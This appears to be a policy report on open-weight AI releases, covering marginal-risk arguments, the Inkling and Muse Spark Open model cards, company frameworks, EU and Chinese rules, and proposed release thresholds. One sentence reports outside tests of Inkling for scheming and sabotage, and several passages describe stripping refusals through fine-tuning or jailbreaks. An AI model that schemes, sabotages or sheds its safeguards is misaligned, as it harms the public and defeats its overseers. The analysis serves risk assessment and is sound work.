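- For weapons and hacking, it tested what the models know and whether they can apply it in realistic settings.
- For general misuse, it used direct harmful requests and tasks in which the models have tools.
- For text, images and audio, it paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages.

It reports that both models' results were in line with other open-weight models in every area.

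Four outside organizations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules on model behavior, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case, and concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

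The table shows some of the refusal and general ability scores from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column is for a test of computer work, including programming.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% | 63.8% |
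| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% | 84.6% |

Inkling did better on FORTRESS's harmful requests than the other open-weight models here, while the models' StrongREJECT scores are nearly the same. But these scores describe Inkling as released, and the company's conclusion depends mostly on what attackers could do with a modified copy. The model card mentions tests of versions with suppressed refusals, but for weapons, hacking and loss of control it gives only conclusions, without scores. The programmer Simon Willison said the card was much shorter than those he expects from American AI labs.

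The conclusion is still plausible. GLM-5.2 was already available, and it beat Inkling on every reasoning and coding test in the card. But a model that is weaker overall could be stronger at one dangerous task, and a reader can't rule that out without the missing scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists estimating worst-case and marginal risk as a problem that needs more research.

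### "Equally dangerous models are already available"

Developers can defend a release by arguing that equally dangerous models are already available, so one more adds little. The argument has five premises:

1. Existing models are as dangerous as the new one after an attacker has modified them.
2. Attackers know about the existing models and can easily switch to them.
3. Having both models is no more useful to an attacker than having one.
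4. The harm doesn't grow with the number of people who use such models.
5. A release that adds little risk is acceptable.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar argument, which some AI companies use to justify weakening their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Much of the analysis also applies to publishing weights.

Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overestimate the danger of a competitor's model, especially if it relies on the competitor's own claims, and wrongly conclude that its own model adds no risk. This mistake is easier to avoid when the competitor's model is open-weight, because the company can download it and then modify and test it in the same way as its own. OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss, so its comparison may have overstated the marginal risk.

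**Awareness and switching.** An attacker may not know which model is most dangerous and may pick a famous one instead. A release by a well-known company could therefore help attackers who would otherwise have used a less dangerous model. Williams and colleagues think switching models is usually easy but can be harder from a closed model to an open one. Switching between two open-weight models of similar size is probably easy for anyone who already runs one.

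Combining two models could help an attacker if one is better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code. Williams and colleagues consider this condition the least likely of the conditions for misuse to hold. Combining the models should add little danger if they have nearly the same strengths, so a developer needs to compare their results on each task as well as on average.

The number of users matters most for accidental harm. If a model sometimes gives harmful health advice or encourages suicide, a second model that does the same will hurt more people if it reaches more people. The argument that a new model adds little risk when similar models already exist therefore works better for planned attacks, where the attacker needs only one capable model.

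The most disputed step in the argument is the inference that a model's risk is acceptable because it adds little to existing risk. A LessWrong post titled *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The existence of another equally careless laboratory wouldn't make this acceptable. The comparison is only partly fair to developers, because a second careless laboratory would nearly double the chance of a pandemic, while a second model with the same abilities may hardly change the chance of an attack.

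But the total risk can be very high even when the marginal risk is small. A comment under the post imagines developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, and could cite that figure to justify taking part in something that nobody should accept.

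Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel in which a worker gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine could have prevented the cancer by protecting the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

### Smaller, cheaper and easier to customize

A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still add risk if more people can use it. Thinking Machines therefore calls a finding of no added capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customization, and ability to handle images and audio could make harmful abilities easier to use.

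The table compares Inkling-Small with DeepSeek V4-Flash, an existing open-weight model of similar size, and with Inkling. The figures come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) and the card for Inkling. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and they largely determine the cost of running it.

| | Inkling | Inkling-Small | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
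| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters | 41 billion | 12 billion | 13 billion |
| Nvidia B300 chips needed for the compressed version | 4 | 1 | – |
| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 20.6% | 34.1% |
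| FORTRESS, harmful requests | 78.0% | 71.6% | 32.0% |

Comparing models by capability alone leaves out who can afford to run them. Inkling-Small is about as capable as Inkling but needs a quarter as many chips. If a chip rents for $5 an hour, running Inkling privately for a week costs $3,360, while running Inkling-Small costs $840. Someone with $1,000, the upper limit for a lone novice in Zhang's classification of attackers, could afford only the smaller one.

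Releasing Inkling-Small may not have added much risk, because an attacker with $1,000 could already use V4-Flash, which is about as capable, similar in size and much less likely to refuse. Marginal risk should therefore be measured against the best model that the same attacker could already afford, and separately for each type of harm. Inkling-Small has far less factual knowledge than Inkling, which may make it less useful for biology than for hacking, at least without a search tool.

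Testers should also compare models at several budgets for malicious fine-tuning. Two models may be equally dangerous after $1 million of it, but if one is nearly as dangerous after only $1,000, far more people could afford to make it dangerous.

Kimi K2.6 already did better than Inkling on all three vision tests in Inkling's model card. Inkling and Inkling-Small may add audio capability, since Inkling-Small beat MiMo V2.5, the only other open-weight model with audio scores, on all three audio tests. But both Inkling models produce only text, so they can't clone voices for a phone scam.

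### Which models to compare with

Thinking Machines based its conclusion on existing open-weight models. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues treat that version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

The choice of baseline matters because the best closed models are usually more capable. Suppose the best existing open-weight model gives an attacker 50 points of help, a closed model would give 80 without its safeguards, and a developer wants to release an open-weight model that gives 70. Suppose also that each attacker uses the most helpful model available.

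| Attackers who can get past the closed model's safeguards | Average help before release | Average help after release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 20% | 56 | 72 | 16 |
| 90% | 77 | 79 | 2 |
| All | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Comparing a model only with other open-weight models assumes that closed models' safeguards always work, while comparing it with a closed model that never refuses assumes that they always fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, and recommend checking how good their safeguards are. FAR.AI's cost estimates support including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the baseline, and leaving out Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol until someone breaks their safeguards too.

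Even a closed model with weak safeguards should count for less in the baseline of existing models than an equally capable open-weight model, because its developer may cut an attacker off halfway through a long project. An attacker who can use the closed model today may therefore still gain from permanent access to a slightly weaker open-weight model.

### Small increases that add up

Suppose a rule allows a release if the new model is no more than 3% riskier than the most dangerous one already available. If each release is 2% riskier than the last, every one of them passes.

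| Releases so far | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |
| 35 | 2% | 100% |

If each release raises the risk by 2% over the previous one, the risk is 22% higher after ten releases (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22) and has doubled after 35. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can compound in this way even if each release looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

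A developer can also get around such a rule by splitting an increase across several releases. A single release that adds 6% would fail, but three that each add 2% would pass. According to the LessWrong post, several developers can also raise the risk at once. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

The risk can also increase by accident, because tests aren't precise enough to reliably detect small increases. Suppose the best existing model answers half of a 400-question test correctly, and a new model's true score is 55%. A standard comparison of the two scores would show no statistically significant difference about 70% of the time. The developer could then honestly report that the new model is in line with existing ones, and the next developer would use 55% as the baseline. Using larger tests, or comparing the models question by question, would reduce this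 problem.

One reckless release can also suddenly raise the baseline against which later models are compared, and if the model's weights are open, the new baseline is permanent. Williams and colleagues note that comparing risk with competitors allows the least responsible company to set the standard for everyone.

If better defenses cut the risk by about 2% between releases, the total would stay roughly level. But a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can't tell whether that is happening.

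### Fixed baselines, ceilings and the case for releasing anyway

One remedy is to compare every new model with the same starting point. If the limit in the example were 10% above the original level, the fifth release would fail. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers often don't make clear which baseline they use. It recommends that they do so, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

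Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body, explains that Anthropic uses a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assesses a model's risk, before considering safeguards. The report also gives the objections that fixed baselines can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others are less strict, and that they ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI. A 2023 baseline also becomes less useful for comparing new models with one another, because almost all of them will be far above it.

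Another remedy is a ceiling on risk that applies regardless of what other developers have released. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line" for a particular danger, and periodically reviewing whether to change the threshold in light of the cumulative trend. They also recommend lighter checks for open-weight models well below the best closed ones. This saves effort on weak models, but a developer's models can stay well behind the leaders while becoming more dangerous every year, so the ceiling has to apply however large the gap is. The LessWrong post mentions a third remedy, limiting how fast marginal risk may rise, though its author hadn't seen anyone propose it.

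Developers can reply that withholding one model doesn't remove the others. If existing models cause $100 million in expected harm a year and a new one would add $1 million, withholding the new one prevents only that $1 million. It also denies the model to researchers, companies and people who defend computer networks. If the model's benefits are worth more than $1 million a year, a ceiling that blocks its release does more harm than good.

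This argument is good for a single release but a poor basis for a general policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Events after the release of gpt-oss support both points. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, so withholding gpt-oss would not have prevented much for long. But neither company published comparable safety tests, so nobody outside those companies knew how much the baseline had risen.

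The reply also doesn't work for the first developer to reach a new level of danger. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it couldn't point to an open-weight model that was equally good at hacking. A ceiling therefore does the most good when it stops the first such model, because once that model is released, every later developer can cite it to argue that withholding its own would change little.

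## Release thresholds used by developers and governments

A release threshold is a condition, fixed in advance, that a model must meet before its developer publishes the weights. A threshold that limits risk can stop the first open-weight model to reach a new level of danger only if someone sets it before that model exists. Several AI companies have written rules that can serve as release thresholds, and the EU and China have rules that come close. Few of these rules contain a number that an outsider could check, and some of the numbers measure safeguards that an attacker can remove.

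### Capability, safeguards and marginal risk

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as how many realistic break-ins it completes. A safeguard threshold sets a minimum for how well safeguards work, such as an interception rate of 95%. A marginal-risk threshold limits how much a release may add to what people can already do.

The three can give opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose a developer has these rules for hacking:

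- Capability: after malicious fine-tuning, the model solves at most 30% of a set of tasks.
- Safeguards: as shipped, it refuses at least 95% of harmful requests.
- Marginal risk: after malicious fine-tuning, it beats the best existing open-weight model, which solves 50% of the tasks, by at most 5 percentage points.

| Imaginary model | Tasks solved | Requests refused | Capability | Safeguards | Marginal risk |
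|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and permissive | 10% | 60% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Strong and strict | 60% | 99% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Slightly ahead of its rivals | 52% | 97% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The safeguard rule blocks the weakest model and allows the strongest to be released. That can be reasonable for a hosted service, where the refusals stay in place. For open weights, the rule ranks the models' danger in the wrong order, because an attacker can remove the strongest model's refusals and then use it to solve 60% of the tasks.

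### Meta's framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, contains all three kinds of rule and more numbers than most frameworks. Meta says its standards apply whether it publishes a model's weights, offers controlled access or uses the model only in its own products.

Meta's framework covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Meta first tests a version of the model without safeguards and gives it one of three risk levels. A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being a material factor. It is Critical if even continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it would be the essential factor in one and Meta can't reduce that risk. All other models are "moderate or lower". Meta may release a High or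 Critical model only after showing that safeguards bring the risk to moderate.

If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it also trains the model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do, much as OpenAI did with its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. When Meta tests an open-weight model's safeguards, it assumes that attackers can retrain the model as well as prompt it.

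| Meta's rule | Kind | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hacking challenges | Capability | Further tests if the model solves 75% or more in any category within ten attempts |
| Attacks on realistic company networks | Capability | High if it completes one within ten attempts without setting off an alert |
| Attacks on widely used software | Capability | High if it produces one working attack on a critical flaw |
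| Knowledge useful for chemical and biological weapons | Capability | None, though Meta compares models with experts where possible |
| Refusals on BioTIER, a biological weapons test | Safeguards | At least 80%, and at least 40% under attack |
| Catastrophes that are impossible without general-purpose AI | Marginal risk | None |

Meta gives the network and software rules as examples, and the BioTIER figures as an illustration, which Meta may tighten for more capable models or riskier kinds of release. It also has numerical thresholds for a model's own tendencies, which fit none of the three kinds. For example, a model that can do two-hour programming tasks should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty.

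#### The hacking rules

The 75% limit in the first row is stricter than it looks. If attempts were independent, a model that solved each challenge only 13% of the time would solve 75% of them within ten attempts. But someone with a private copy can easily make more than ten attempts, and a model with a 12% chance per attempt would stay under the limit, at 72%, yet solve nearly every challenge within 50.

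Until Meta has run the harder tests, it treats a model that reaches the limit as High and won't release it. This is a sensible default because a delay in testing also delays the release.

A single success is enough to trigger Meta's software rule if an attack on the flaw could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss. GLM-5.3's attack on a popular browser might well have qualified, in which case Meta's rule would have stopped a release that Z.ai went ahead with.

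For a model that can do this, Meta lists further safeguards to test, including filters, limits on use, identity checks and monitoring for abuse. None of these would restrict someone running a downloaded copy. Meta also suggests giving such a model to defenders first. Read strictly, the framework would rarely allow Meta to publish the weights of a model with High hacking ability unless its built-in safeguards still work after retraining.

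#### The refusal rule

On BioTIER, a model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum falls to 40% under each attack in a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe responses to 20% of plain requests and 60% of requests that use the most effective attack. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

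Whether 40% is lax or strict depends on which attacks are in the portfolio. If it contains only jailbreak prompts, the bar is low, and readers learn little from it about a model that anyone can retrain. If the portfolio includes fine-tuning, as Meta's assumptions about open-weight attackers imply, the bar is very high, given how cheaply Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals. Meta doesn't define the portfolio in the framework but promises to list the attacks and explain its choices in a report on each model.

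The rule also doesn't specify a sample size. If a model refused 80 of 100 requests, the Wilson interval would run from 71% to 87%, so the true rate could easily be on either side of the limit.

#### The baseline

Meta uses a marginal-risk rule to decide which catastrophes its framework covers. An outcome counts only if people couldn't bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". The hacking scenarios similarly use a world without frontier AI as the baseline. These baselines don't change as new models are released, so Meta can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another AI model such as GLM-5.3.

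But Meta defines uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people with a task, as comparisons with a group that has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A model could look dangerous against the first baseline but harmless against this one. Meta doesn't say which result it would follow if the two differed.

#### What changed in 2026

Under the first version of the framework, from February 2025, Meta would not release a High model and would stop developing a Critical one. Under the second version, it can proceed in both cases with sufficient safeguards. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the first version, interpreted it as mostly meaning that Meta wouldn't publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. The post also described the threshold for hacking as very high.

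Meta lowered the bar for rating a model High in the second version. Previously a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it only has to contribute substantially to one. More models should therefore be rated High, but that rating no longer rules out a release. Whether the new version is stricter for open weights depends almost entirely on how honestly Meta tests whether its safeguards withstand retraining.

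Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom Wang supervises, can approve a model's release. Wang is also responsible for building competitive models, which creates a conflict of interest. In August 2026 Meta said it would give its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for future models, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. This could reduce the conflict if the directors have enough technical help to use their authority.

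### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and says the model met the thresholds for release.

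The announcement includes no safety scores. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". Seven weeks later, that report doesn't seem to have appeared.

It is also unclear which thresholds the model met. Meta says it used the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which has a different name from the April framework. Meta may have kept the figures of 75%, 80% and 40%, but the announcement doesn't say so.

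Meta has been more forthcoming about closed models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the first model in the series, runs to more than 150 pages and covers the evidence behind the decision to launch. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* does the same for the next version. Under the April framework, Meta should promptly update a model's report when it moves the model from a closed service to an open release. Muse Spark Open was such a release, and outsiders most need a full report when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

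The missing details matter because Muse Spark Open is easy to modify and to run privately. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes ready-made support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, methods also used to remove refusals. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, and Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers. An attacker who owns them wouldn't have to rent a server from a company that might notice the misuse.

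Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's best model when it came out. It is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which Meta had already offered as a closed model. Meta released version 1.3 on September 2 without deciding whether to publish its weights, then released the Muse Wonder series three days before Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the new series is the company's most capable and is available through a paid interface that Meta controls.

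When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it hadn't said whether it would publish the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Wang said this was because Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

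Neither reason refers to a threshold. "Security" could mean that Muse Wonder is too dangerous to publish, but Meta also has a commercial reason to sell access to its best model. Meta seems to hold back its newest model and publish an older one. This gives Meta some experience of how people use a model before it releases the weights, but it does not limit how dangerous the published models can become, since the older model it publishes next year may be more capable than Muse Wonder is now.

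### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Mistral

Most published company policies rely on capability thresholds. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a company usually defines dangerous abilities and uses test results to judge whether a model has reached them. A model that has reached them needs stronger safeguards. The companies METR compares include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon.

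The High threshold that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss is a capability threshold of this kind, but OpenAI hasn't published its numbers for biology. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework also contains a marginal-risk rule, which has no numerical threshold. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

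The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in words. A model that reaches one may need better protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. If a model is dangerous enough that Google has to protect its weights from theft, it would be inconsistent to offer them for download, as Google does with Gemma, its family of open-weight models.

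In February 2025, Amazon committed not to deploy a model that exceeds its critical capability thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The thresholds cover weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and are also defined in words rather than numbers. If Ergo crossed a threshold, Amazon would have to rely on safeguards built into the weights, because filters and account checks on its servers wouldn't be enough to meet this commitment.

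Among European releases, these rules probably matter most for Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for companies to set risk limits and show that their safeguards can withstand modification.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. A developer must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

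A model qualifies only if its weights are public and its license lets people freely use, change and share it. Muse Spark Open may not qualify because its license has "limited commercial terms". Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta derived from Muse Spark and published in August, is a better candidate because it has the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. All the duties apply to these models, whatever their license. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that leading models tend to fall into this category, so the exemption mostly benefits smaller ones.

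As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is

6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Muse Spark Open, which has 42 billion active parameters, would reach the EU's limit of 10²⁵ calculations after training on about 40 trillion tokens, not counting reinforcement learning. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens took less than a four-hundredth of that limit. A developer can argue that a model above the limit isn't dangerous, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as dangerous. Meta's framework treats a model as frontier AI if its training took 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure, or if it is especially capable in a dangerous area.

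The EU's limit is a capability threshold that uses computing power as a stand-in for ability. This measure is easy to check but crude, because two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in hacking ability, particularly if one developer included hacking practice in training, as Z.ai did.

A developer whose model crosses the limit can still release it, but must test it, including with attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Kitson reports that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require assessments before release.

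#### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define risk levels by measurable capabilities, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. Each company chooses its own numbers for these capability thresholds. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter, and left some sections as placeholders for a company to fill in.

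The Code also sets a threshold for safeguards, but without a number. Safeguards must be robust enough against adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and how robust depends partly on how the company distributes the model. This requirement is hard to meet for a dangerous open-weight model, since no published defense has held up against a well-resourced attacker. A company could still comply by showing that the model isn't dangerous even after modification.

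A company may also skip some steps, including outside evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. This marginal-risk comparison is stricter than comparing a model with those competitors have released, because the earlier model must have been properly assessed. It could still allow small increases in risk if the tests used to compare the models are imprecise.

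Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the Code. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, has called the EU's approach flawed. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

### The United States and China

In the US, an executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for voluntary government review of models before release. The order can't by itself stop a developer from publishing weights, but it would help with open-weight models by giving reviewers access while the developer can still change its mind. CAISI's public assessment of GLM-5.3 came after the weights were out, when it could help defenders prepare but not affect the release.

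China has a numerical safeguard threshold. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, later developed into a national standard, explains how to test these services. The tester draws at least 300 questions from a bank of those the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of questions it should answer.

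These samples are too small to measure refusal rates precisely. If a model refuses 95% of 300 questions, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from 91.9% to 96.9%, so the true share of questions it fails to refuse could be as high as 8%.

A bigger limitation for judging catastrophic risk is that the questions a model should refuse mainly concern forbidden political content and discrimination, so a score of 95% is little evidence that the model would refuse to help with weapons or hacking. The test also applies to a service, which can have filters around the model. A Chinese company could pass with its hosted chatbot and then publish the same model's weights without those filters. The 2023 rules exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, and they set no separate test for publishing weights.

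In Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse and colleagues recommend red lines that come closer to a release threshold. The red lines are based on capabilities, but they are voluntary, and the developer decides whether to suspend a release.

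## What a release threshold should require

The simplest release threshold is a minimum interception rate. For example, a regulator could require a model to stop at least 99% of harmful requests before its developer may publish the weights. This rule limits harm only if testers can measure the rate, the rate stays about the same after release, and a higher rate means less harm.

### Testing the argument for a minimum rate

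Testers can measure accurately enough how often a model stops harmful outputs if the release rule specifies the requests, the attacks, the grader and the treatment of uncertainty. Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of a set of distinct harmful requests. If that is five failures in 1,000 requests, the Wilson interval for the failure rate extends to 1.2%, so the model may not meet a 99% minimum. If it is eight failures in 1,600, the interval ends just below 1%. Developers can run a test of that size. The rule also needs a limit on false alarms.

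The rate is much less likely to stay the same after release. Transformer reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 15 fine-tuned versions of each of eight open-weight models. In 74 of the 120 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 5 percentage points. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that an evaluation of the released model does not carry over to the versions people make from it.

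A regulator would do better to base a release threshold on what a model can do once its refusals are removed than on whether the refusals survive modification. People can remove a weak model's refusals as easily as a strong one's, so requiring refusals to survive would block harmless models along with dangerous ones.

Whether a higher interception rate means less harm depends on how much skill the harm takes. Encouraging a distressed person to hurt themselves takes no skill, so a model that does this half as often probably causes about half the damage. Breaking into a well-defended network takes a lot of skill, so one expert answer can matter more than a thousand poor ones, but the interception rate counts them all equally.

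| Harm | Does the measured rate still apply? | Does a higher rate mean less harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice given by accident | Mostly, since few of these users modify a model | Yes |
| Harassment or a simple scam on impulse | Mostly | Yes, though other tools are easy to find |
| Misuse of a company's chatbot | Only if the company retests after adapting the model | Yes |
| Break-ins by an organized group | No | Hardly, since skill matters more |
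| Biological weapons | No | Hardly, for the same reason |

A minimum rate is therefore a reasonable condition for the first three rows. It gives almost no protection for the last two, and a developer could decide to publish a dangerous model because it scored high.

### A strict model and a permissive one

Suppose Model A refuses 99.5% of harmful requests but, once modified, is better at hacking than any existing open-weight model. Model B refuses only 70% and adds no dangerous skill. The best existing open-weight model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks after modification. The table applies three possible release rules to both models.

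| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused as shipped | 99.5% | 70% |
| Hacking tasks solved after modification | 60% | 30% |
| Refusal rule: refuses at least 95% | Pass | Fail |
| Worst-case capability rule: solves at most 50% after modification | Fail | Pass |
| Marginal-risk rule: at most 5 points above the best existing model | Fail | Pass |

For hacking, the refusal rule gets the order wrong, since attackers can remove A's refusals.

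But if people send 100,000 harmful requests to unmodified copies of each model, A answers 500 and B answers 30,000. Some of B's answers could hurt a person in crisis or help someone stalk a former partner, even if B is bad at hacking. B's developer can prevent most of these answers with more refusal training before release. The same training wouldn't remove A's hacking skill, so A's developer has to reduce that skill or keep the weights private.

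This suggests using both kinds of rule for different purposes. A limit on worst-case capability should determine whether the weights can be released. A minimum refusal rate, with a limit on false alarms, should then apply to everyday harms.

The capability and marginal-risk rules agree here only because of where the capability limit is set. If the limit were 25%, B would fail even though it adds nothing to what attackers already have. If it were 70%, A would pass despite being the most dangerous open-weight model yet. A marginal-risk rule would still block A, but it can also let risk build up over many releases that each add a little, so it works better as an addition to a fixed limit than as a replacement.

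*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states a worst-case condition precisely. In slightly simplified form, it is

max M(a(θ)) ≤ τ, for every attack a that costs no more than B,

where θ stands for the model's weights, a(θ) for the weights after an attack, M for the score on the dangerous skill, B for the attacker's budget and τ for the limit. The paper takes the highest score over several test formats, and measures it at the numerical precision at which people will run the model. The budget has to be part of the rule, because with unlimited money an attacker could train a dangerous model from scratch.

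### How wide the safety margin should be

Testers can try only some of the attacks that fit a given budget, so an attacker may reach a higher score than any the testers find. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones, because more people can modify them and nobody controls where they run. Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower that level should be.

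A simple example gives some idea. Suppose a model brings the public $1 million in benefits a month for two years. If it turns out to be over the danger limit, it also causes $100 million in harm a month. A developer that hosts the model notices after one month and withdraws it, while one that published the weights can't. If p is the chance that the model is over the limit, the expected benefit minus harm, in millions of dollars, is

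- 24(1 − p) + (1 − 100)p = 24 − 123p for the hosted model
- 24 − 2,400p for the open-weight model.

Hosting the model is worthwhile if p is below about 20%, but publishing the weights is worthwhile only if p is below 1%.

Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 50% of a set of tasks, and that the testers' estimate of what attackers can achieve has a standard error of 6 points. To be 80% sure that the true figure is under the limit, the developer of a hosted model needs a measured score of about 45% or less. To be 99% sure, the developer of an open-weight model needs about 36% or less. The gap between these scores shrinks if the host is slow to notice harm. But a margin several times wider than sampling error alone would require seems justified when a mistake could be catastrophic.

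The hardest part is knowing how wrong the tests could be. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. A company in that position can't honestly claim to be 99% sure that publishing a model's weights would be safe, though it can still host the model and watch how people use it.

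### Tiered access

A developer that can't justify publishing a model's weights still has intermediate options between full release and no release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making access depend on demonstrated safety.

| Access | Which models | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Those that a credible standard rates as low-risk | Anyone |
| Verified downloads | Those above a safety threshold that offer clear scientific benefits | Researchers with checked credentials and adequate security |
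| Sandbox | Those that people can study without holding the weights | A wider group of researchers and developers |
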